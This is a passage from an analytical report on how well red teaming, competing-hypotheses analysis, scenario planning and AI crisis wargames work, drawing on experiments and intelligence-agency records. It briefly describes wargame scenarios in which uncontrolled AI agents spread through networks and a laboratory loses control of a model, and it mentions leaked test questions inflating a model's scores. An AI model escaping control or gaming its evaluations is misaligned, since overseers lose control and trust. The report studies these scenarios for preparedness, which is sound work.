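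A language model might still be useful for finding faults. It could compare every assumption in a 200-page launch document with the test results, a job few people would do carefully. A developer could test whether the source of a criticism matters by planting several errors in a launch plan and giving review groups the same criticisms of some of them, labelled as a colleague's opinion, an assigned advocate's case or a language model's output. If the label affects how many further errors the groups find, sincerity matters. If the groups correct the criticised errors equally often under all three labels, the information is useful whatever its source.

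### Early tests of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but by 2004 researchers at MITRE could find only one experiment that had tested whether it worked.

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran that experiment, and the Joint Military Intelligence College published it in January 2000. Folker gave analysts at military intelligence centres two problems, each with fewer than 20 pieces of evidence, and compared those who used structured hypothesis testing with those who used less formal methods. The structured method markedly improved accuracy on one problem and had little effect on the other. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) wrote in a summary that Folker found significant advantages and concluded that intelligence analysis would benefit from more structure, but an improvement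 on one of two problems is weak evidence for that conclusion.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues at MITRE gave 24 employees of a large research company a harder task: investigating the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The Navy had considered three causes: a crew member rammed the powder bags too hard, friction produced a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. Nobody has established which is right, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy.

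Participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. After each round they divided 100 points among the three causes according to how likely each seemed. The early evidence favoured ramming and sabotage, but the later evidence counted against both, which left friction as the best-supported cause by the researchers' ratings. Half the participants learned the method and rated each item as it arrived. The others just read the evidence, then filled in the same table at the end.

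Participants gave more weight to evidence that supported their favoured cause, but they seldom misread evidence against it as evidence for it. Cheikes and colleagues measured this bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in a cause and that person's ratings of the next round of evidence for it.

| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with intelligence experience | 0.30 | 0.18 |
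| Participants without it | 0.19 | 0.77 |

The method greatly reduced the bias among people who had never worked in intelligence. It made no significant difference among those who had, perhaps because they showed little bias to begin with. Most people who assess AI models have no intelligence background, so they may resemble the group that benefited.

However, that group had only 12 people, seven who used the method and five who didn't, and the researchers had not planned to compare participants by experience. They also counted each person nine times, once for each cause in each of three rounds, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 12 can justify. Across all 24 participants, the difference in bias was not significant. The method also failed to change first impressions. At the end, both groups still gave the most points to ramming, an average of 36 with the method and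 43 without.

The mix of views among the people filling in the table may matter as much as using the table at all. In *The CACHE study* (2008), participants used software based on the method. Those who worked alone or in groups with mixed views became much less biased, while like-minded groups became more biased. The experiment had only nine groups of three students, and because everyone used the software, it can't show whether the software helped. Still, the results suggest that an AI team whose members all expect a model to be safe shouldn't rely on the table to correct them.

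### Fifty analysts and four tribes

A later experiment, unlike the *Iowa* study, used a task with a correct answer. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to learn the method in a half-day session before the test and the other half to learn it afterwards.

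The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. They also knew which of the characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 46% for the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

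| | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether different assumptions would change the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

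Training made the analysts more thorough in several ways but not noticeably more accurate. The observed difference in accuracy was 3 percentage points. With so few people, there could still be a real effect, since the result taken alone is compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 29. But an intelligence agency that requires the method needs some evidence of a gain, and this result provides little.

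The method's neglect of prior probabilities, here the population shares, may be partly to blame. The tribes made up 30% (Conda), 45% (Dengo), 20% (Bango) and 5% (Acanda) of the population. Dividing each correct probability by the tribe's share shows how strongly the evidence alone favours it:

Conda 46/30 ≈ 1.5; Dengo 31/45 ≈ 0.7; Bango 15/20 ≈ 0.8; Acanda 8/5 = 1.6.

On the evidence alone, Conda and Acanda are almost equally likely, at about one in three each. An analyst who interpreted all 12 items perfectly but ignored the population shares would have had to guess between the right answer and the least likely one.

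In a questionnaire after the task, the same analysts gave each of the four tribes a probability. These should add up to 100%, but the average total was 154% among untrained analysts and 177% among trained ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained analysts were much better at judging which evidence was useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for untrained analysts. Yet the trained analysts who were best at this gave no more accurate probabilities than the rest. They seem to have learned which clues mattered but not how to combine them.

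The researchers got a larger improvement by adjusting each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%, which reduced the average error by 35%. For example, a safety team might put the chance of leaked test questions at 90%, a real improvement at 60% and a model that refuses more of everything at 30%. These add up to 180%, so the correction takes 26.7 points off each and leaves about 63%, 33% and 3%. Averaging the corrected answers of two or three analysts reduced the error further. An AI company could do these calculations in a spreadsheet.

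One objection is that the tribe problem was too neat, since real evidence may be missing, ambiguous or false. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the scenario listed all four hypotheses and so the experiment couldn't test the step in which people try to think of explanations they have missed. That step might be the most useful one for an AI team that has thought of only one reason for a good test result.

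Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, addressed part of the objection by using evidence from sources of varying reliability, with a larger sample of 227 people. Martha Whitesmith tested whether the method reduces confirmation bias and the effects of the order of evidence, and another team tried it on legal decisions. Including the earlier work, about six experiments have been done, and overall they show little or no benefit to the quality of people's judgements and possibly some harm, although parts of the method may be useful.

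### Why reviewers disagree

Stephen Coulthart reached a more favourable conclusion in a dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*. Coulthart evaluated 12 structured techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy and analysis of competing hypotheses. A reviewer who re-examined these three techniques in 2023 still found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for analysis of competing hypotheses.

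Timing explains some of the disagreement. Coulthart wrote before the tests on British analysts, Whitesmith's experiment and the study with 227 people. The main direct tests at that point were Folker's, which had one success in two attempts, and MITRE's, which found a benefit for people without experience. A reviewer could fairly call those results promising.

The reviewers may also have counted different things as evidence. A broad search includes research on parts of a method, such as considering several explanations, and those parts may work even if the full eight-step procedure doesn't. The choice of outcome also matters. MITRE's experiment supports using the method to reduce bias in people without experience, but it doesn't show whether the method improves accuracy.

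Coulthart's findings fit the later results better than the favourable verdict suggests. Coulthart concludes in the dissertation that weighing evidence appears to be more important than seeking evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. But the method's distinctive rule is to rank hypotheses by the evidence against them. Only five of the 25 trained British analysts followed that rule, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Those 19 may have been right, since ignoring favourable evidence discards information.

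Support for devil's advocacy is more stable, largely because reviewers can cite studies in which it worked better than consensus or unchallenged expert advice. Nemeth's work doesn't overturn those findings. An AI company can still reasonably appoint a critic if it has no sincere dissenter, but a company that has one shouldn't use an appointed critic to avoid listening to that person.

### Transparency instead of accuracy

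Defenders of structured techniques can reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer recommends analysing competing hypotheses for controversial issues, where analysts want "an audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. On this view, a table can be useful even if its author reaches the wrong conclusion, because a colleague can use it to find the mistake.

This defence is reasonable, and the British experiment tests it. An audit trail is useful only if the conclusion follows from it. Among the trained analysts, the final conclusion matched the analyst's own revised table in 16 of 25 cases. In the other nine, the table would not have shown a reader why the analyst reached that conclusion.

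Each group had 16 analysts whose workings demonstrably led to their conclusions. These were the only untrained analysts whose workings the researchers could check, because the other nine had recorded too little. The other nine trained analysts had tables that disagreed with their conclusions. The table therefore has a real advantage if somebody reviews it, because the reviewer can see such a disagreement and ask the analyst to explain it.

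More seriously, the marks had no fixed meaning. Only one of the 25 trained analysts applied the scoring rule consistently from one piece of evidence to the next, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose consistency the researchers could judge. If "inconsistent" means "slightly surprising" in one row and "almost impossible" in the next, a reader who sees every mark may still not follow the reasoning. Artner and colleagues noticed a similar problem in a small sample of real intelligence reports, where the logic behind particular techniques was not always clear.

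Organisations make this worse by changing the method without renaming it. According to Dhami and colleagues, the UK Defence Intelligence manual tells analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. Bayes' rule also uses these likelihoods, but multiplies them. With addition, evidence that would be almost impossible under a hypothesis lowers its total by only a few points. Two readers who think they know the method could interpret the same total quite differently.

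Written reasons may work better than marks alone. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which 20 students used either the ordinary method or an extended version that also required them to state their premises and answer critical questions. Students who used the extended version stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. These outcomes are close to what the method's defenders promise, but the study did not establish that the students were more accurate.

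An AI developer that puts such a table in a risk report should therefore define each mark in advance and give a reason for every important one. In the earlier example of the possibly leaked test, if the developer writes only "inconsistent", an outside reviewer has almost nothing to question. If the developer writes "one harmful answer in 26 fresh questions, which would happen about 20% of the time even if the model had improved", the reviewer can check the arithmetic, ask for more test questions and decide that the mark was too harsh.

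## Scenario exercises and simulation games about AI

Analysts use analysis of competing hypotheses to explain existing evidence, but AI developers also have to plan for events that haven't happened. In scenario exercises, people work out several possible futures, and in simulation games they act within one. Two experiments suggest that writing scenarios makes forecasts less accurate. Hundreds of people have practiced handling imagined crises in games about AI, but there seems to be no public record of a government or company changing its plans because of such a game.

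### Why detailed stories spoil forecasts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies how well experts predict political events, described two experiments in a 2005 book. In both, developing scenarios made predictions less accurate, as Artner and colleagues note. A likely reason is that an outcome seems more probable once someone has spelled out the ways it could happen.

Suppose the makers of the hypothetical symptom checker estimate a 10% chance that they will withdraw it within a year. A second group estimates the chance of each of four separate scenarios that together cover every way this could happen, without ever considering withdrawal as a whole.

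| Main reason for withdrawal | Judged probability |
|---|---|
| A regulator orders the product off the market | 6% |
| A patient's family sues | 5% |
| A leak exposes patients' conversations | 4% |
| Anything else | 5% |
| Total | 20% |

Each of these figures looks reasonable, but they add up to twice the first group's estimate for the same outcome. If the second group also sees a 90% chance that the product will still be on sale, its probabilities total 110%, which is impossible. The British intelligence analysts who judged four tribes separately made the same kind of mistake. Scaling the figures down so that they total 100% only partly solves the problem, because the probability of withdrawal is still 18%.

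Detail can also help, since the first group's 10% may have been too low if it had forgotten about leaks. But people rarely break down every outcome in equal detail. A sales team that wrote five stories of success and one of failure could persuade itself to launch, and the same kind of imbalance could lead a safety team to decide against launching.

### Preparing without predicting

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, who wrote a handbook of structured techniques, replied to Tetlock that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures that policymakers may encounter, not to predict. This partly answers him, since a fire drill is useful even if nobody has estimated the chance of a fire.

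Preparation costs money, however, so someone has to judge whether a future is likely enough to prepare for. Suppose a plan for withdrawing the symptom checker costs $100,000 and would save $800,000 if the company ever had to withdraw it. The plan is worth buying if the chance of that is above 12.5%. The group whose stories added up to 20% would therefore buy the plan, although the group that said 10% would not. Inflated probabilities can thus distort preparations as well as forecasts. Heuer and Pherson's defence works best for cheap measures that would help in many futures, such as a reliable way to contact every user.

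The best-known success story for scenario planning is that of the oil company Shell. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) credits scenario planning with helping Shell far outperform its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis, which would be an improved outcome (level 5). But people remember Shell because it did well, and nobody has a matching list of companies that wrote scenarios and were still caught unprepared, or that paid for preparations they never used.

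A fair test of scenario writing would randomly assign planning teams either to write scenarios or to spend the same time on ordinary planning. Outsiders would put every team through a simulated year of events that no team had seen, and record how quickly each team reacted and how much it lost. The score would have to include money spent on unneeded preparations. If the scenario teams did better only when the year resembled one of their stories, the method would depend on predicting events correctly.

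### Expected futures that arrived early

AI developers have a particular reason not to plan around a single expected future. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

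| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
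| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Forecasters disagreed widely on the mathematics problem. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is far sooner than the researchers' forecast of 2054, but still no reason to expect a solution in 2026. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, and a company that plans around the median ignores both.

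Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was about 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking, which is one of the abilities a safety team most needs to anticipate.

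Todd's explanation of the errors is a good argument for scenarios. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and Todd often picked a number halfway between the two. If a model would score 30% on some test of dangerous abilities under the slow trend and 90% under the fast one, neither trend leads to a score of 60%, though that may be a sensible average. Safeguards designed for a model at 60% would be excessive if progress slowed and inadequate if it didn't. With two scenarios, the developer could decide what it needs in each, and which early result would show that the fast trend was continuing.

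*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the rapid development of superhuman AI, was one of the most accurate forecasts, though it looked extreme to many readers when it came out in 2025. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But it underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. An equally detailed scenario about stagnation would have been badly wrong, and it is easy to pick out the accurate one afterwards, so the success of *AI 2027* doesn't refute Tetlock.

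A developer should not simply move every date forward, either. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Technical progress was very fast while economic change was slow, and a planning group that assumed the two would move together would have left out that combination. It would also be rash to drop the slow scenario because Todd's scoring covers a single 18-month period in which one acceleration upset many forecasts at once.

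### A game about the race to advanced AI

Simulation games add other people's decisions to a scenario. In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game about the development of advanced AI, two teams typically represent states, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions without knowing what the others will do. Each team also divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which shows how AI advances depend on earlier ones. A facilitator then works out the combined results of the moves and tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

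Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An expert in eliciting knowledge interviewed the three senior facilitators, who described AI races that made the world less stable and international agreements that were hard to sustain. They also said that cybersecurity mattered a great deal and that sudden crises could change the course of a game.

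The races are weaker evidence about real companies and governments than one might expect from 43 games, because all the games shared a basic design. The designers set out to simulate a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players started with rivals already competing. Teams also have only two policy actions per turn, so an action used for caution can't be used for anything else they want to do. The players may have shown how companies and governments would behave under pressure, or only how people behave in a game about a race. Running some games with a different rule, such as letting teams verify that a rival has also paused, would help tell which.

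The evidence also comes from the memories of facilitators, some of whom had helped design the game. Facilitators are likely to remember a dramatic betrayal better than a dull turn in which everyone cooperated.

### Crisis exercises for governments

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but often means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The simulations' designers expect US government policy on AGI to develop through crises, rather than mainly in advance, and want officials to have plans ready.

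*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one exercise. In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit the United States and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set about a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer networks around the world.

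The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed for the attack. Their response to China would be incompatible with their response to terrorists or a rogue AI, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Many pointed out that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government might need those companies' help to analyse the attack.

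A developer can act on that last point now by deciding who would take the government's call and checking whether its records would show if one of its own models was involved. Many players also thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but they thought so only because the agents in the scenario had already spread so widely, which makes this conclusion less informative.

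IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a similar exercise, in which players in US government roles faced ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of another, a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI, a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. CIGI called its findings preliminary and urged governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

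In these exercises, officials mostly respond to a crisis caused by somebody else's AI. Red teaming at an AI company would have to start earlier, with the company's own plan. An exercise on animal welfare came closer to that. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to look for faults in their current tactics, which they would have to carry out themselves in a world with AGI. According to *AGI animals wargame*, moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly pushed animal welfare aside, and mass mobilisation struggled against political crackdowns. An AI company could test its plan in the same way by having its own managers play the six months after a launch, while colleagues play users, competitors and regulators.

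### From new concerns to changed plans

Most of the published results are lists of concerns and recommendations.

| Exercise | What came out of it | Highest level with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Intelligence Rising* | Facilitators' impressions of what players did and learned | 1 |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Capabilities and plans that players wanted | 1 |
| CIGI and Privy Council Office | Recommendations to governments | 1 |
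| Animal welfare wargame | Weaknesses in the players' own tactics | 1 |
| Exercise based on *AI 2027* | One player's report of changed thinking | 2, from the player's own account |

The player in the last row is Steven Adler, who played a rogue AI in an exercise with about a dozen people and then wrote *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. The title clearly states an effect at level 2, and there is no reason to doubt that Adler meant it. But people who were unmoved by a game are less likely to write about it. The exercise also assumed that AI would develop as fast as in *AI 2027*, and that assumption, rather than anything that happened during the game, could make a player more worried.

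Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate evaluation of how *Intelligence Rising* affects its players. That evaluation could strengthen the evidence for level 2 if it includes estimates from before and after the game.

There seems to be no public record of these games changing plans or decisions (levels 3 and 4). That doesn't prove they had no effect, since governments keep many contingency plans secret and most of these exercises are recent. Even a visible change would be hard to attribute to a game. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players in another RAND exercise proposed better biological surveillance and early warning. If the government later funds such a system, it may be because of the exercise or because health officials had wanted one for years.

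RAND is well placed to test whether AI games change officials' plans. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of its games by October 2025, with players including policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Girven also co-wrote a RAND study that criticised intelligence agencies for making little effort to check whether structured techniques improved their work, and the same criticism could soon apply to AI games. Organisers could ask officials before a game what plans their office has, then ask again six months later. Officials who had signed up but were still waiting for a place would make a reasonable comparison group.

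### Stories first, then numbers

Scenario exercises usually don't produce an estimate of how much to spend on the dangers they identify. To address this, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing storytellers with insurance underwriters, who price risk for a living.

Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. The description is precise enough for an insurer to look up which of its customers are in the affected streets.

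For AI, the process would work as follows.

1. One team invents catastrophes and describes each in detail, including what caused it and what might have limited the damage.
2. Underwriters who did not write the stories estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into summary figures.
4. The teams repeat the process regularly, and each team's work informs the other's next round.

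Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round should move some from the last group into the second. Analysts who rely only on past events leave out both of the other groups, and a simple insurance model shows how much difference this can make. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of λ per year and their cost doesn't depend on how many occur, then

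expected loss over t years = λ × t × average loss per catastrophe.

As an example with invented figures, suppose products like the symptom checker have caused one $1 million incident every two years, an expected loss of $0.5 million a year. The storytellers then describe an update that gives every user with chest pain the same bad advice. The underwriters put its probability at 1% a year and its cost at $300 million, which adds $3 million a year to the expected loss. The total is $3.5 million a year, seven times the estimate based on past incidents alone.

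Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also argue for combining scenarios and estimates, because an estimate gives an incomplete picture of the risk without scenarios, and people can't use scenarios to weigh risks against benefits without estimates. They criticize most published AI risk estimates for measuring only what a model can do, and not how an attacker would behave or how the harm would come about. On this view, the scenarios that the EU's code already requires need to be paired with estimates.

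The probability estimate is the weakest part of the proposal. The terrorism programme specified the attack, so only its cost had to be estimated. Insurers know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but nobody has records of how often an AI system causes a new kind of catastrophe. In the example, raising the guess from 1% to 3% would add $6 million a year, which is more than everything else in the calculation combined.

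Carpenter and colleagues want "thick" stories, rich in causal detail, and expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. But Tetlock's experiments suggest that such detail may make an unlikely event feel probable. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers sensibly prevents writers from grading their own stories, but the underwriters still have to read the stories and may be swayed by the detail. This effect would be easy to test by giving some underwriters a one-line description of a catastrophe and others the full narrative.

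The arithmetic also works only if the events are separate. If a second story describes the same faulty update reaching patients through a hospital's website, adding its cost to the first may count one disaster twice. One flaw could also set off several catastrophes together, and Touzet and colleagues warn that published estimates tend to neglect such connections. Carpenter and colleagues accept that no number of rounds can guarantee that the teams have thought of the disaster that eventually happens. Their evidence is a mathematical model in which, under certain assumptions, the process works better than relying on past events, and they have not reported a trial with real underwriters.

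A developer could still try a small version without relying on the total. It could ask two or three outsiders to estimate the probability and harm of each scenario separately, then see which estimates would change its decision. If the launch looks acceptable when the faulty update has a 1% chance but unacceptable at 3%, the developer should first find out how it tests updates.

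## Records from intelligence agencies and a nuclear site

Records from organisations that have used red teaming for years show how it works outside experiments and games. Two audits found that structured techniques add possible outcomes to intelligence reports and risks to project registers, but neither audit checked whether the additions were right. Three attempts to appoint an official critic went worse. CIA managers resisted one until it lapsed, another influenced American policy with analysis that was mostly wrong, and an Israeli unit gave a good warning that its superiors ignored.

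### Sixty-three intelligence reports

For a pilot study that RAND published in January 2017, Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence documents and found signs in 18 of them that the analysts had used a structured technique.

| Sample | Documents | With a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
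| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 (29%) |

Six in 29 is lower than one might expect, because the CIA had a reputation for promoting these techniques and its assessments were long enough to include them. Some analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely in most cases because nearly all the CIA papers had a note explaining the research design.

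Ten of the 18 documents used alternative scenarios, though one did so only in a short box. The others used indicators, brainstorming, an assumptions check, a Team A/Team B debate, what-if analysis or historical analogies. None visibly used analysis of competing hypotheses or devil's advocacy, so the only evidence on those two techniques is still from the experiments.

The reviewers judged that the documents that used a structured technique covered a wider range of outcomes. The others often showed deep knowledge of their subject, but many gave a single forecast, usually that current trends would continue, without stating the assumptions behind it. One of the better papers was a CIA assessment in the form of an assumptions check. It set out four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement, the evidence for and against each, and what would follow if that assumption was wrong. An appendix gave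 the authors' confidence in each assumption and noted dissenting views.

This is weaker support for the techniques than it sounds. More than half of the 18 papers were about alternative scenarios, so they covered several outcomes by definition. All 18 dealt mainly with uncertain future events, where analysts have more reason to consider alternatives than they do on a topic such as the range of an existing missile. The reviewers also knew which papers used a technique when they judged them, unlike the panel that scored the torpedo premortems.

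Neither the reviewers nor the agencies' own quality reviews examined whether the forecasts came true. In interviews in 2014, Artner and colleagues found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected its analysis. Many analysts considered the techniques too slow for everyday work, and supporters replied that using them early saves time on editing later, but nobody had the figures to settle the disagreement.

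A wider range of outcomes is at most a changed document (level 3), and it may have no further effect. Artner and colleagues doubted that senior officials would have time to follow the reasoning behind several opposing outcomes if a paper had no clear conclusion. An AI company's red team would have the same problem if it sent the chief executive four scenarios and no recommendation.

Artner and colleagues propose a better test. An agency would pick a question that it once couldn't answer but now can, such as the properties of a secret weapon that has since appeared in battle. It would then check whether structured techniques had helped analysts get the answer right. An AI developer could run this kind of test much sooner, because it can find out within months of a launch whether users behaved as its documents assumed.

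### Premortems at Savannah River

Some of the most detailed records of premortems in routine use come from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. Staff there tried the method shortly after Klein's article appeared in 2007 and identified 46 risks in about two hours. The premortem then became a standard way to begin a project there. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a May 2017 review, covers 39 of these sessions over almost eight years. EFCOG is an association of contractors that work at US Department of Energy sites.

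The site's version follows Klein's steps but takes longer. A senior member of the project first describes the plan, including the start of operations, because some design faults cause trouble only once the plant is running. Participants then have up to 20 minutes to write, compared with two or three in Klein's version. Finally, the whole group works out how to handle every risk. A team may also invite a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project.

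The 39 sessions produced 1,232 risks. Each session lasted about three hours and produced an average of 32 risks, with totals ranging from 11 to 60. Project teams usually went through the work later, activity by activity, to look for risks they had missed. Of the 425 risks that reached project registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the other 112 came from the later reviews.

One might conclude that a premortem is nearly three times as good at finding risks as the later reviews. But the premortem came first, so it got the credit for every risk that both methods would have found. Suppose that each method, working independently, finds a share p of all the risks. The method used first finds p, the other adds p(1 − p), and the first method's share of everything found is

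p / [p + p(1 − p)] = 1 / (2 − p).

This equals 74% when p is about 64%. Two equally good methods could therefore have produced the split at Savannah River. Both would then have missed about 13% of the risks, which would appear in no register. The two searches were probably not independent, since many of the same people took part in both, but the example shows how much the order of the searches matters.

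The premortems missed some serious risks as well as trivial ones. Of the risks identified in the premortems, project teams rated 13% as high and attributed another 6% to force majeure, meaning events beyond anyone's control. EFCOG found roughly the same proportion of major risks in the later reviews. At that rate, about 21 of the 112 risks the premortems missed would have been major.

Many of the risks raised in premortems may not have been worth recording. EFCOG had ratings for 19 projects, and project premortems produced 34 risks on average, so 19 premortems would normally yield about 650 risks. If the 425 registered risks came from the same projects, only about two-thirds of the premortem risks reached a register. EFCOG doesn't explain the difference, but some of the missing risks may have been duplicates, and others may have looked less convincing after the meeting.

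People who used the method wrote the review, and its contact person was a risk manager at the site. They say other methods identify "a fraction" as many risks but give no figures for those methods, and they had no control group of projects that began another way. Most importantly, they don't say which risks came true.

An AI developer could avoid that gap with little effort by keeping the list of risks from each premortem, marking a year later which ones had occurred, and adding the problems nobody had foreseen. After a few dozen launches, it would know whether its premortems found real dangers, which no one can determine from the eight years of records from Savannah River.

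### A devil's advocate for the CIA

On 4 October 1973, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely in the immediate future. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel two days later. William Colby, who had been director of the CIA for about a month, accepted that the agencies had the facts but misread them. He wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that analysis needed an "automatic challenge" to the consensus.

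Colby had recently removed one source of challenge. In 1973 he abolished the office whose board questioned every national estimate, the agencies' joint judgement on a major subject. He gave its work to a group of senior officers, each responsible for a region or topic. According to the CIA's historical study *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the new arrangement had nothing equivalent to the board's collegial review.

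Colby's staff predicted that everyone would want a challenge mechanism but argue over the details. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for coordinating the agencies, had a staff member act as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, then asked how to make the role permanent. The staff took until November to write a proposal. Most of the current and former managers they had interviewed disliked the idea, and any such scheme would need their cooperation.

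Some of their objections were good. They expected an appointed advocate to take more and more extreme positions, partly because everybody would know the advocate was playing a role. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary case that the agencies had no reason to think correct. Managers also pointed out that many papers had tight deadlines. They preferred that analysts, branch chiefs and colleagues question each draft as it developed. That proposal was less convincing, because analysts and their managers had been free to do this before October 1973.

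The proposal's options ranged from an occasional challenger to a new office as large as the group of senior estimating officers. Its drafters noticed that managers generally found the options "least likely to have a real impact" the most acceptable.

Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, wanted a challenger to remind analysts of what they might have overlooked, not to present dissent to policymakers. He thought a fresh perspective would be more useful than deep knowledge of the subject. In a harsher memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", George Carver, the head of the senior estimating officers, argued that majorities are only sometimes wrong and that a permanent challenger would imply a lack of confidence in the analysts.

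In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. A paper would get a devil's advocate if it was unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if wrong. The advocate would be an experienced senior officer who followed the paper from start to finish and, in the most serious cases, helped write a report for the director. These terms were sensible, except that Carver, as head of the senior estimating officers, would decide when to appoint an advocate. No record of a decision by Colby has come to light, and the proposal lapsed.

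The episode shows how an organisation can agree with the principle of challenge and still avoid it, though not whether an advocate would have improved the estimates. The CIA set up a lasting unit only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Two days after the attacks, its director ordered a "red cell" to be created to think unconventionally, and it was running within days. Colby had a similar failure to point to, but he let managers discuss the remedy for more than a year while memories of it faded. An AI company could repeat the mistake if, after a bad launch, it asked the head of product to decide in due course which future launches need a red team.

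### Team B, influential and mostly wrong

In August 1975 a board of presidential advisers asked for a rival assessment of Soviet nuclear weapons, and Colby put off this outside challenge too. Critics of the CIA had grounds for complaint, because the national estimates of the 1960s had repeatedly predicted far too few Soviet intercontinental missiles. The CIA study compares those estimates with the actual numbers.

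| Year of estimate | Expected number of launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
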